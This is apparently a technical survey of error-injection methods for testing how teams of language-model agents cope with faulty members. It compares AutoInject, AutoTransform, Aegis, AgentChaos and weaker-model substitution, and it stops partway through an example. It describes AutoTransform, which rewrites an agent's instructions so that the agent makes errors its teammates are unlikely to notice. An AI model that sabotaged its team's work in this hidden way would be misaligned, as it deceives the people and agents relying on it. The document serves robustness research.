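# Random error injection as a model of faulty but non-adversarial agents in language-model teams

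## Faulty agents without bad intent, and why researchers simulate them

Random error injection is a method for testing how a team of language-model agents copes with an unreliable member. A researcher takes a working team, corrupts a chosen share of what one member writes, and measures how much worse the team's result becomes. The errors serve no goal and stand in for an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as misreading the task, inventing a fact, or starting a loop one step too late. Engineers have tested computer hardware in much the same way for decades, but researchers have used the method on teams of language models for only a few years.

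### Agent teams and their structures

A language-model agent is a language model with a role set by its instructions and, often, tools such as a code interpreter. An agent team consists of several such agents that exchange messages to complete one task. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Messages Go Wrong* that, however a team organises its work, any agent's output may become the input to a later step.

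In a three-agent software team, a coder might write a function from a description, a tester run it on a few inputs and report the results, and a reviewer read the code and the report and decide whether the function is finished. All three may well be the same model with different instructions. If the coder starts a loop at 1 when the task requires 0, whether the team still delivers a correct function depends on whether the tester tries an input that exposes the skipped step, how the reviewer interprets the report, and whether anyone can send the code back.

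That last point is a matter of structure, meaning who sends messages to whom. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, borrow three structures from management science:

- **Linear**: messages pass one way along a chain, A → B → C. The coder hands over to the tester, the tester to the reviewer, and nothing comes back.
- **Flat**: messages pass in both directions among equals, A ↔ B ↔ C. The tester can ask the coder for a correction, and the coder can object.
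- **Hierarchical**: one-way and two-way messages occur together, A → (B ↔ C). Coder and tester argue it out under a reviewer who leads.

The same paper also defines the structures as graphs, where "hierarchical" means a tree with a single root, in which every other agent has exactly one incoming link and there are no loops. The informal pattern doesn't meet this definition, because the exchange B ↔ C is a loop. Neither does a debate in which one judge hears two debaters, although the paper classes a system of that kind as hierarchical. The looser sense, a team that works under a leading agent, fits the experiments better.

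### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the field that studies how far one can justifiably rely on a computer system, gives distinct meanings to *failure*, *error* and *fault*, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the definitions that the field still uses as a reference. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause, or judged cause, of the error.

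In the software team, the fault is whatever made the coder start the loop at 1, perhaps a weak model or a specification that was no longer in its context. The error is the wrong line of code. The failure occurs when the team delivers a function that returns wrong answers.

The chain also repeats at every level, because the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. Seen from inside the coder, handing over bad code is already a failure. To the tester, the same code arrives as a fault from outside. This is what makes error injection practical for language models, whose inner workings are hard to read. A researcher who corrupts the coder's message starts the chain at the point where the coder's failure enters the team, and can leave open what went on inside the model. (The price is that the cause drops out of the experiment, which matters a good deal if the cause is what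 one wanted to learn about.)

Not every error causes a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the outcome depends on the system's structure and behaviour. The most important part of the structure is any redundancy, whether or not it was designed as protection. Behaviour matters because the faulty part may never be used, or may be overwritten in time. For example, a reviewer who rewrites a whole function for readability can remove a bad loop without noticing it. An agent team's *resilience* is how little its score falls when one of its agents is faulty, and it depends on all of these ways an error can be removed or have no effect.

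### Accident, malice and Byzantine behaviour

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues also classifies faults by whether somebody introduced them in order to cause harm. Those faults are malicious, and all others are nonmalicious. A nonmalicious fault may come from a mistake the person is unaware of, or from a deliberate decision that turns out to be a bad one. Either can be an accident, but some very harmful mistakes come from people who lack the competence for the job they have taken on. The taxonomy classes these separately as incompetence faults, so that they are not hidden under the word "accident".

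The categories describe human developers and operators, so applying them to agents is an analogy, but a useful one. When a capable model drops a minus sign once in a hundred tasks, the error resembles an accident. Repeated errors on the same kind of task by a model too weak for its role resemble incompetence, and neither case involves an intent to do damage.

"Byzantine" faults can fall on either side of this division. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which imagines generals camped around an enemy city, able to communicate only by messenger, some of them traitors. The story represents a computer system in which a malfunctioning component gives conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper shows that, with plain oral messages, an algorithm can guarantee agreement among the loyal generals if and only if more than two-thirds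 of all the generals are loyal. One traitor among three is too many, because exactly two-thirds are loyal.

The term "Byzantine" describes a component's behaviour, not its motive, although it comes from a problem about traitorous generals. A broken sensor that reports 20 degrees to one computer and 90 to another is Byzantine too. The Byzantine assumption allows a faulty component any behaviour, including the worst, so a defence that holds under it also holds against accidents. But Avižienis and colleagues warn that such a conservative assumption requires more redundancy and more complicated machinery, which can make the system less dependable overall. Most people running an agent team want to know how much worse the work gets, on average, if one member is simply not very good, and a worst-case guarantee doesn't measure that.

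An agent is faulty when its output contains more errors than its normal version would produce. The fault is non-adversarial when those errors aren't selected for their ability to mislead the team or escape notice. A rough test is whether the agent would switch to subtler errors if its reviewer became more vigilant. A saboteur would, but a blundering coder would keep making the same errors. Some of the coder's errors will still happen to be very hard to spot.

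Huang and colleagues write about "clumsy or even malicious agents" and use two methods to make an agent faulty. AutoInject, which rewrites randomly chosen lines or sentences of an agent's messages so that they are wrong, is closer to clumsiness. AutoTransform is closer to malice because it rewrites the agent's role instructions so that the agent itself produces errors that are hard to detect.

### Why inject errors at all

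Language models make many mistakes on their own, but researchers also inject errors deliberately. The classical reason for injecting faults is that natural failures are rare. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer noted this about running computers in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, a 1997 survey, and added that field conditions vary enough to cast doubt on the statistics and that engineers find it hard to recreate a failure in a large system. Zhou and colleagues give similar reasons for injecting communication faults into agent teams, noting that many of these faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for on a live system.

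Researchers have several reasons to simulate errors in the content of an agent's work, and the rarity of natural errors is probably the weakest. Strong models rarely make such errors on easy tasks, but weak models often make them on hard ones. A bigger problem is that natural errors aren't labeled. When a team delivers a broken program after forty messages, somebody has to read the log and decide where things first went wrong, and two careful readers may disagree. An injector records which line it changed. Researchers also can't set the rate of natural errors. They can't make a coder be wrong in exactly one message out of five, so they can't plot the team's score against the amount of error.

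Natural errors also pose a worse problem, which more data does not fix. Agents err mostly on hard tasks, where the rest of the team is also weakest. This is especially true when one model plays all the roles, as Huang and colleagues say it does in most current systems, because whatever causes the coder to err is likely to cause the reviewer to err too. Comparing the tasks where the coder erred with those where it did not would therefore mix the damage from the error with the difficulty of the task. Random injection separates the two because chance decides where the errors occur, so they affect easy tasks as well as hard ones.

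### From radiation chambers to agent teams

Programmers were already planting known bugs in source code in the 1970s to estimate how many real ones their testers had missed. If testers find 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 real ones, they have presumably found about 80 per cent of the real bugs too, which implies a total of about 50, with 10 still undiscovered. This estimate depends on the assumption that planted bugs are as easy to find as natural ones. Error injection in agent teams relies on a similar assumption.

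Hardware engineers used more physical methods. Hsueh and colleagues describe forcing currents onto the pins of a chip, putting a modified socket between the chip and its board, or exposing the chip to an electromagnetic field. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden placed a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and irradiated one processor with heavy ions. The other served as a reference, so any difference between the two revealed a flipped bit.

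Software injection is cheaper. A program overwrites a register or a memory cell, for example when a timer runs out or when execution reaches a chosen instruction. In tests with one such tool, Xception, up to 73 per cent of the faults affecting certain functional units of a processor led to wrong results that no detection mechanism caught.

Researchers in Vienna injected faults into one fault-tolerant computer, MARS, by three physical methods and got different types of errors from each. Faults at the pins exercised the detectors outside the processor more, while radiation and electromagnetic interference exercised the software checks more. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, extended the comparison to a software method. Judging whether a defence works therefore requires knowing what kinds of error it was tested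 against.

The method moved from single machines to distributed software and then to "chaos engineering", the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running service to see whether the rest keeps working. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies it to single agents that use tools. Before each tool call, the test program chooses at random, at a set rate, whether to return a timeout or a damaged response instead of the real one. Zhou and colleagues lose, delay or corrupt messages between agents but leave the agents' own reasoning alone. In this report, by contrast, a faulty agent sends a message that is already wrong, and the message arrives intact.

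Error injection has the same limit in language-model teams as in hardware. Hsueh and colleagues point out that injection suits only emulated faults and cannot provide figures such as the mean time between failures. It estimates how likely the system is to fail given a fault, but finding out how often that fault occurs requires observing real use.

### The study by Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues ran the central experiment on faulty members of agent teams, which they first posted in 2024 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They took six existing systems, two for each of three team structures, and made one member of each system faulty.

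| System | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final result | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer | All four |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester | Code only |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User | All four |
| SPP | Flat | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant | Code only |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge | All four |
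| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic | All four |

MetaGPT imitates a software company with standard operating procedures. Self-collaboration splits programming among an analyst, a coder and a tester. In Camel, an agent in the role of "user" keeps refining what an "assistant" produces. SPP (Solo-Performance-Prompting) is only loosely a team, since a single model plays all the personas. In MAD (Multi-Agent Debate), two debaters argue before a judge, and AgentVerse recruits agents as the task requires.

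As the table shows, one faulty agent makes up half of Camel's team but only a fifth of MetaGPT's. Because Self-collaboration and SPP handle only code, MetaGPT alone represents the linear structure on the other three tasks, and Camel alone represents the flat structure.

The four tasks, each scored from 0 to 100, were these:

- **Code generation**: HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems. The score is the share that the team's program solves at the first attempt.
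- **Mathematics**: CIAR (Counter-Intuitive Arithmetic Reasoning), 50 questions with hidden traps, scored by accuracy.
- **Translation**: 100 sentences drawn at random from the hardest part of CommonMT, where choosing the right word takes common sense. BLEURT-20, a learned measure of translation quality, supplies the score.
- **Text evaluation**: FairEval, 80 comparisons between answers from two chatbots, ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B. The score is the share of verdicts (win, tie or loss) that match the human label.

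These sets are small, so one CIAR question is worth two points and one FairEval verdict 1.25, compared with about 0.6 for a HumanEval problem. The researchers also average the four scores, although a translation with one wrong word can keep most of its BLEURT score while a program with one wrong line usually scores zero.

The main experiments used teams powered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 generated the corruptions throughout. Both models have long been superseded, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The researchers ran everything at temperature zero, a setting at which the model picks its most probable next word each time and repeated runs vary little. Agents messaged one another directly, without intermediate summaries that might have filtered out errors. In the main experiments, only one agent was faulty at a time, and the researchers didn't tell the others,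 so an agent testing code had no more reason than usual to suspect errors in it.

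## Choosing how to make an agent faulty

A researcher can make one coder in a team unreliable in at least four ways. They can rewrite the coder's instructions so that it makes mistakes, corrupt its messages after it has written them, alter the replies its program receives from the language model, or give its role to a weaker model. These methods differ in how precisely the researcher can set the amount of error, and in whether the errors resemble those of an agent that is merely unreliable.

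| Method | What the researcher sets | What varies from run to run | Non-adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the instructions | The text of the role | How many errors the agent makes, where, and of what kind | Only if the text doesn't call for hidden errors |
| Corrupting finished messages | The share of messages and lines, and the type of error | Which lines go wrong, and how | Yes, if chance picks the lines and nobody selects errors that work |
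| Altering the model's replies | The kind of fault and the call it hits | What the agent's program does with a damaged reply | Yes, but most such faults are breakdowns, not mistakes |
| Substituting a weaker model | The model and its role | Nearly everything about the errors, which depend on the task | Yes |

Researchers can also combine methods. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) edits prompts, rewrites responses and reroutes messages within one framework. Someone with access to a model's weights can damage them directly, but users of commercial models can't.

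### Rewriting the instructions

AutoTransform, Huang and colleagues' procedure for rewriting an agent's instructions, needs only the agent's role description. A language model identifies the task and how it could go wrong, then rewrites the description so that the agent keeps its role but makes mistakes its teammates are unlikely to notice. The agent produces these mistakes as it works, so they fit the conversation, and the method can be applied to any role that can be described in words.

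AutoTransform requires an agent's mistakes to be hidden, which makes the fault adversarial and the method a poor model of random error. It leaves out the errors that any tester would catch, so each error probably harms the team more than one from an agent that makes mistakes at random.

The researcher also can't set the amount of error. Huang and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5 agents put syntax errors into a chosen share of their code lines, and the agents mostly missed the target:

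| Target share of lines | Average achieved | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.56% | 3.65 | 0% | 14.30% |
| 40% | 9.49% | 26.70 | 0% | 90.10% |

Both averages are far below their targets, and doubling the target multiplied the average by six. But I think the spread at the 40% target is a worse problem than the low averages.

The agents' error rates were between 0% and 90.1%, with an average of 9.49% and a standard deviation of 26.70 percentage points. The highest standard deviation possible with that range and average is about 27.7, which would require every run to have an error rate of either 0% or 90.1%. The agents came close to this. Most runs had few bad lines or none, and roughly one in ten had a program that was almost entirely broken. Hardly any run had an error rate near 9.49%, so a team's score at that "rate" would have little meaning.

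With a current model, AutoTransform would presumably come much closer to the requested error rate. It would also hide its errors better, making them even less like ordinary mistakes.

### AutoTransform against AutoInject

By default, AutoInject corrupts a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of the faulty agent's messages. Averaged over the three team structures, AutoTransform lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 teams by 11.42 points and AutoInject lowered them by 12.12. With GPT-4o, AutoTransform had the larger effect, lowering scores by 18.22 points, compared with 11.28 for AutoInject.

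Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the GPT-3.5 result. First, as a conversation grows longer, an agent under AutoTransform loses track of its instruction to make errors and prioritizes its teammates' newer requests for corrections. Second, its errors have to be subtle, so it sometimes produces none, whereas AutoInject produces an error every time. GPT-4o follows instructions better, so by their explanation both weaknesses lessen and AutoTransform does more damage.

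The paper's other results allow some checks on this. Here are the points lost on each task:

| Task | GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | GPT-3.5, AutoInject | GPT-4o, AutoTransform | GPT-4o, AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 19.88 | 25.58 | 23.21 | 21.55 |
| Mathematics | 10.61 | 4.89 | 14.38 | 9.71 |
| Translation | 4.00 | 2.24 | 12.49 | 0.09 |
| Text evaluation | 3.20 | 3.59 | 11.88 | 3.00 |
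| Average over tasks | 9.42 | 9.07 | 15.49 | 8.59 |

On GPT-3.5 there is almost no overall difference. Averaging over tasks instead of structures weights the six systems differently, and that alone puts AutoTransform slightly ahead. On GPT-4o the gap is about seven points with either average. Most of it comes from translation and text evaluation, and little from code generation.

If long conversations weaken AutoTransform, it should do more damage to an agent that works alone, with nobody asking for corrections. It does. A single GPT-3.5 agent's code score fell from 58.41 to 3.92 under AutoTransform and to 15.24 under AutoInject. In mathematics the score fell from 24 to 8 and 18 respectively, and in text evaluation from 41.25 to 18.75 and 32.50. Translation is the exception: AutoInject lowered the score to 61.08, but AutoTransform left it at exactly 68.42, which suggests that the new instructions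 changed nothing there. (Over the four tasks, the AutoTransform scores average 24.77, although the paper prints 21.66.)

So teammates undo more of AutoTransform's damage than of AutoInject's, as the explanation predicts, but long conversations may not be the reason. An agent under AutoTransform can repair its code when the tester reports a problem, whereas AutoInject at its default setting corrupts the repaired code too, even in a short conversation.

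The part of the explanation about GPT-4o is less well supported, because GPT-3.5 wrote AutoInject's errors even for GPT-4o teams, while under AutoTransform the faulty GPT-4o agent wrote its own. GPT-4o reviewers therefore faced a weaker model's errors under AutoInject than under AutoTransform, and the gap may reflect which model wrote the errors as much as how they entered the team. Having GPT-4o write AutoInject's errors too would separate these two possible causes.

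Results from other models are mixed. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, a hierarchical team lost 18 points in mathematics under AutoTransform and 4 under AutoInject. With Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, AutoTransform did more damage than AutoInject in linear teams (61.9 points against 35.1) but less in flat ones (37.8 against 40.2) and hierarchical ones (9.2 against 20.5). These results don't establish that better instruction-following makes AutoTransform more harmful, though it may well do so.

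Huang and colleagues also had a Camel team program the game Snake, and the two methods produced very different errors. Under AutoTransform the game started, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed and the left key sent it upwards. Under AutoInject the program didn't run because it lacked a start-up call. They conclude that AutoInject's direct corruption is more destructive. That's reasonable for a game, but in an accounting system a crash would be much better than a program that runs with errors, because somebody would notice the crash.

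### Injecting errors to create labelled failures

An injector that works on messages doesn't have to choose errors at random. In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted training data for a different problem, identifying the agent at fault and its kind of mistake from the log of a failed run. Existing hand-annotated collections of such logs were small. Who&When, for example, has 184 labelled errors.

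Kong and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) start with runs in which a team succeeds at temperature zero. A language model then introduces an error by altering what a chosen agent reads or replacing what it writes. The error suits the task, such as an infinite loop in code or a plausible miscalculation in mathematics, and belongs to one of 14 types that other researchers derived from more than 150 natural failures. Kong and colleagues keep a run only if the team then fails. This gave them 9,533 labelled trajectories (complete records of a run) from six agent frameworks and six sets of tasks. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini.

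Training on these data raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.99 to 26.51, above the 20.24 of OpenAI's much larger o3. The model's score for naming the faulty agent rose from 35.78 to 76.53 on Aegis's own test runs, where the errors were injected, but only from 49.88 to 51.14 on Who&When, where people labelled the errors. Performance on Who&When peaked after two passes through the training data and then declined, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the model learning the style of the synthetic errors. Injected errors can evidently have a recognisable style even when their categories come from natural failures, and AutoInject's errors might too.

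Aegis wasn't built to measure resilience and can't be used to do so. It contains only failed runs, so it leaves out the errors that teams survived, which a measure of resilience has to count. Keeping only failed runs also favours errors that are more likely to cause failure. No agent in Aegis has a motive, but this selection makes the sample closer to the errors a saboteur would choose than to those an agent would make by accident.

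### Altering replies at the programming interface

An agent's program usually exchanges requests and replies with its language model over a network. Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues built AgentChaos to damage the replies on their way back to the program. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists their paper as accepted at the 2026 conference on Automated Software Engineering.

AgentChaos imitates faults such as server errors, empty or truncated replies, garbled characters, and replies that break the required format. It is meant to find weaknesses before a system goes into service, and it requires no changes to the agents' own code. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* lists 65 fault configurations, five agent systems and four models for version 0.1.0, and reports that the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by up to about 50 percentage points. That figure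 is the worst case across many combinations, so it does not show engineers how large the fall usually is.

Damaging a model's reply differs slightly from corrupting a message between agents. An agent may call its model several times before it sends anything, so the fault can affect a plan or a tool request that no teammate reads. The agent's program also treats the damaged reply as the model's own output and may keep it in the agent's history.

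These faults are clearly non-adversarial, since a dropped connection has no aim. However, they are a poor model of an agent that makes mistakes, because most of them look like breakdowns. A program can detect an empty reply and ask again, but a false reply that is confident and well-formed is harder to detect.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates injected runtime faults from a model's own reasoning errors. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, is a separate work from AgentChaos. It contains 25 clean runs and 250 runs with one of ten operational faults, such as a slow tool or a request sent to the wrong agent. Models must identify the fault from the record of the run. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested, named the right type in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 10% for random guessing among the ten types.

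Zhang and colleagues also compared each faulty run with a clean run on the same input to verify that the intended fault had an effect. Agents altered with AutoTransform would often fail such a check.

### Substituting a weaker model

An agent can be made faulty by running it on a weaker model, which makes its own mistakes, so researchers don't have to invent them. In *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a software team with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, all running on Alibaba's Qwen Plus. They then switched one role at a time to the weaker Qwen1.5-32b, ran each configuration ten times, and counted how many of the project's six functions the team completed.

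The full-strength team completed everything. A weak engineer made the project fail, although the team still produced plenty of code. Weakness in any other role lowered the completion rate but did not make the project fail. A weak tester even made the work cheaper, because it found fewer defects and sent less back to the engineer. Randomly corrupting the tester's messages might well not reproduce that effect, since it changes what the tester writes but does not directly change how often the tester finds defects.

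Xu and colleagues found that when a team has several weak members, the losses roughly multiply. If two members would each reduce the team's result to 80% of its normal level on their own, together they would reduce it to about 64%. The evidence comes from one small project, so the rule needs more support.

Debates allow a closer look at what a substitution changes. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had three agents answer a question, read one another's reasoning over two rounds, and settle the answer by majority vote. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.6% alone and the weaker Mistral-7B 34.0%. This is what happened when one Mistral agent replaced a Llama agent:

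| Team on MMLU | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama agents | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Two Llama agents, one Mistral agent | 51.8% | 43.6% |

The substitution lowered the score after debate by 14.2 points, but 9.8 of those points were lost before the debate began, because a worse voter had replaced a better one. Only the remaining 4.4 points came from the discussion. If a study reported only the final score, the whole loss would appear to come from the weak agent's influence on its teammates. The loss was much smaller with the stronger GPT-4o-mini. Replacing one of three such agents with Mistral lowered the score after debate from 82.2% to 80.8%, which is within the statistical noise.

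According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), weaker models also lack the capacity to judge the quality of other agents' opinions. An agent whose messages AutoInject corrupts can still understand an objection, but a weak model may not. This makes substituting a weaker model a more realistic way to simulate incompetence than corrupting messages, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. As with other natural errors, the weaker model's errors are unlabeled and experimenters can't set their rate.

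The opposite case is a capable agent with bad information. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), honest agents receive a false claim before a debate. On 114 ethics questions with the model GLM-4.7-Flash, misinforming one agent of three lowered accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, and misinforming all three lowered it by 32.5. Giving one agent a relevant true passage changed accuracy by only 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so the loss comes mainly from the falsehood rather than the extra text. The misinformed agent is non-adversarial, but how random its fault is depends on how the false claim is chosen.

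An agent that answers multiple-choice questions at random would be simpler still. With four options, it would be wrong three times in four, whether the questions were easy or hard. Published team experiments with such an agent are hard to find, perhaps because it would give no reasoning, and agents in a debate persuade each other in large part through their reasoning.

### Which method for which question

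The choice depends on what the researcher wants to learn:

- To find out how a team's score changes with the amount or type of ordinary error, corrupt finished messages at random and count every run, including those in which the error did no harm.
- To find out whether a team can withstand a member that hides its errors, rewrite the instructions, measure how many errors the agent actually made, and call the result a test of sabotage.
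- To train or test a tool that finds the culprit in a log, build labelled failures as Aegis does, and check the tool on natural failures as well.
- To find out whether the software survives outages and malformed replies, alter the replies at the programming interface.
- To find out what happens if one role runs on a cheaper model, use that cheaper model, and measure its score alone first.
- To find out how a team handles a false source, give the false fact to an otherwise sound agent, with a true passage of the same kind as a control.

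Random message corruption is the best starting point for modeling an agent that is unreliable but not adversarial, because it is the only one of these methods that lets the researcher set the error rate and still have the errors fall at random. Putting a weaker model in the same role is then a useful check on the results. If a team design copes well with injected errors but badly with the weaker model, the injected errors leave out something that matters in practice.

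## Injecting errors at a set rate

AutoInject edits the faulty agent's finished messages before its teammates read them. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents*, the first version of their paper, describe a procedure with these steps:

1. The researcher chooses a task, an agent to make faulty, two error rates and a type of error.
2. The agent writes a message, and AutoInject intercepts it.
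3. With probability P_m, the *message error rate*, AutoInject selects the message for corruption. Otherwise the message goes on unchanged.
4. In a selected message, AutoInject picks a share P_e, the *within-message error rate*, of the lines of code or sentences of text.
5. A language model (the rewriter) receives an introduction to the task, the type of error and one of the picked lines, and writes a wrong version of that line.
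6. The wrong lines replace the originals, and the message goes on to the teammates.

The message that contains the team's final result is exempt, so that the team has a chance to recover.

By default, P_m is 1.0, P_e is 0.2 and the errors are semantic. These settings model a very bad coder rather than one who makes occasional mistakes. If the coder sends a 20-line function, four of its lines are wrong, and so are a fifth of the lines in every later version it sends.

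### The rewriting instructions

The rewriter works from one of five instructions. There are two for code and one for each of the other tasks:

| Task and type | What the rewriter must do |
|---|---|
| Code, syntactic | Introduce a syntax error, such as a missing colon or parenthesis or a misspelling, but keep the indentation and add no annotation |
| Code, semantic | Introduce a bug that makes the program produce wrong results |
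| Mathematics | Change the sentence's meaning and the calculation, so that the solution contains faulty logic or a wrong calculation |
| Translation | Produce a bad translation that loses the original meaning or uses bizarre words |
| Text evaluation | Reverse the sentence's meaning |

These instructions call for errors of differing severity. The example in the text-evaluation instruction goes further than the instruction's own rule. It changes the statement that ChatGPT's response is more comprehensive into a complaint that the response is one-sided and prejudiced, while a plain reversal would only call it less comprehensive. A teammate who reads the rewritten sentence therefore sees a new argument against ChatGPT in place of the original one in its favor.

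The syntactic instruction for code protects the indentation and rules out annotations, but the semantic instruction does neither. Python uses indentation to determine which lines belong to a loop, so a careless rewrite could move a line out of the loop or stop the program from parsing. A program that doesn't parse would have a syntactic error instead of the intended semantic one.

A stray comment could matter even more. Huang and colleagues show a case in which a team caught an error in uncommented code but missed it when the code included a comment that the bug had been fixed. A rewriter that adds comments might reveal the error or help hide it, and either would change what the experiment measures.

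### Syntactic and semantic errors

Huang and colleagues' definitions of the two error types are confusing. They define syntactic errors as mistakes that violate logical or factual correctness in a given context, and semantic errors as statements that are logically sound and syntactically correct but are irrelevant or fail to carry out the instruction. Read literally, these definitions would make a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0 a syntactic error, because its logic is wrong, but the paper uses such a loop to illustrate semantic errors.

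The rewriting instructions are a better guide and follow programmers' ordinary usage. A *syntactic error* makes the code malformed, so it does not parse or run. A *semantic error* leaves the code or text well formed but makes the result wrong.

Here is a function that adds up a list of prices:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(len(prices)):
        result += prices[i]
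    return result
```

It has five lines, so at P_e = 0.2 AutoInject replaces one. A semantic error in the third line might look like this:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
        result += prices[i]
    return result
```

And a syntactic error in the same line might look like this:

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for i in range(len(prices))
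        result += prices[i]
    return result
```

The semantic version skips the first price. For the prices 3, 4 and 5, it returns 9 instead of 12. But it returns the right total for 0, 4 and 5, and for an empty list, so a tester who tried only those inputs would approve it. The syntactic version lacks a colon, so Python can't run it on any input and reports the line with the error.

Some errors are harder to classify. A misspelled keyword is a syntax error, but code with a misspelled variable name still parses and crashes only if the program reaches that line. The instruction lists misspellings as syntax errors without making this distinction. Huang and colleagues also call the missing start-up call in their Snake game syntactic, although a program without that call still parses. Sorting injected errors by their effect would be clearer: the program is rejected before it runs, crashes while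 running, or finishes and returns a wrong answer.

The distinction is of little use outside code. No parser checks a translation or a paragraph of mathematics before a teammate reads it, and the instructions for those tasks produce only semantic errors.

### How much error reaches the team

The expected share of corrupted lines in everything the faulty agent writes is P_m × P_e, as long as AutoInject is equally likely to select long and short messages. With both rates at 0.2, the share is 4%, or an average of four wrong lines across five 20-line messages. The default setting puts that many into every message.

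The average conceals how unevenly those lines fall. AutoInject decides on each message separately, so the chance that all of n messages escape corruption is (1 − P_m)ⁿ. For five messages at P_m = 0.2, the chance that at least one is corrupted is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

About 33% of runs therefore contain no injected error. Another 41% contain one corrupted message, 20% contain two, and 6% contain three or more. With AutoInject, the researcher sets the exact probability of an error, but the proportion of erroneous messages in a single short run can be far from that probability. Huang and colleagues' claim that AutoInject allows exact control over the proportion therefore doesn't hold for such runs.

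Averaging in the runs that had no injected error makes the measured damage smaller. Suppose a team's average score falls by 10 points at this setting. If the runs without an injected error score as they would have anyway, which is roughly true at temperature zero, the other 67% of runs fall by an average of 10 / 0.67, or about 15 points. The 15-point figure is the relevant one for deciding whether a team can survive a corrupted message. The 10-point figure estimates how much a coder who errs in a fifth of its messages lowers the team's score overall.

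The number of messages also matters. This is the chance that a run contains at least one corrupted message:

| Messages from the faulty agent | P_m = 0.2 | P_m = 0.4 | P_m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 49% | 78% | 94% |
| 5 | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 9 | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |

In a linear team, a coder may send only one message. In Camel, which pairs a "user" with an "assistant", Huang and colleagues counted an average of 9.31 rounds in conversations where no errors were injected and the final code was correct. If each agent speaks once per round, the assistant writes about nine messages. At P_m = 0.2, Camel would then have at least one corrupted message in 87% of runs, compared with 20% for the linear team, so a difference in their scores would partly reflect how often each team was exposed to errors.

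Injection can also change the length of the conversation. With AutoInject running, Camel's successful conversations averaged 8.89 rounds, slightly fewer than without it, but its unsuccessful ones rose from an average of 9.79 rounds to 11.57. A team that struggles writes more messages and so receives more errors. Researchers should therefore report both the rate they set and the number of corrupted messages each team received.

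P_m and P_e aren't interchangeable, even when their product stays the same. With P_m at 1.0 and P_e at 0.2, every message has some bad lines. With the values swapped, four in five messages are perfect and the rest are entirely wrong. The average share of bad lines is 20% in both cases, but a reviewer can easily recognise an entirely wrong message and ask for another, which will usually be clean, whereas asking again doesn't help when every message has some bad lines.

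### What chance decides and what it doesn't

AutoInject randomly selects which messages to corrupt, but how it picks the lines within a message is less clear. Huang and colleagues specify the share of lines but not the rule for picking them, and in an appendix to the 2025 version they claim deterministic control over where the errors go. The natural reading of the procedure is that the lines are drawn at random. This is also better practice, because a fixed rule such as "every fifth line, starting with the first" would corrupt the opening line of every function. That line contains the function's name, and changing the name makes every test that calls the function fail. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the rule in Huang and colleagues' published code, or draw the lines at random and record the draw.

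The instructions require the rewriter to make the line wrong, so the content of an injected error is not random. Accidental slips don't always break the program. A programmer may choose a misleading name, test for something that can't happen, or do a calculation twice, and the program still works. Injected errors are therefore more reliably harmful, and a coder with 20% of its lines corrupted is worse than one who slips in 20% of them.

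The rewriter isn't trying to persuade anybody. As Huang and colleagues describe it, it receives the line and an introduction to the task but not the conversation, so it can't prepare an excuse for a particular reviewer or pick the line that the tester is likely to skip. This keeps the fault non-adversarial, even though Huang and colleagues first presented P_m as a practical way for a malicious agent to hide its identity. An honest agent that errs in only some messages produces the same pattern.

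Working on one line at a time makes the errors artificial in a different way. An agent that misunderstands a task usually misunderstands it consistently, so that its code, its explanation and its examples all contain the same mistake. AutoInject changes isolated lines and leaves the rest of the message as it was. Take this solution to a simple problem:

- The train covers 120 km in 2 hours.
- Its speed is therefore 60 km/h.
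- In 5 hours it covers 300 km.

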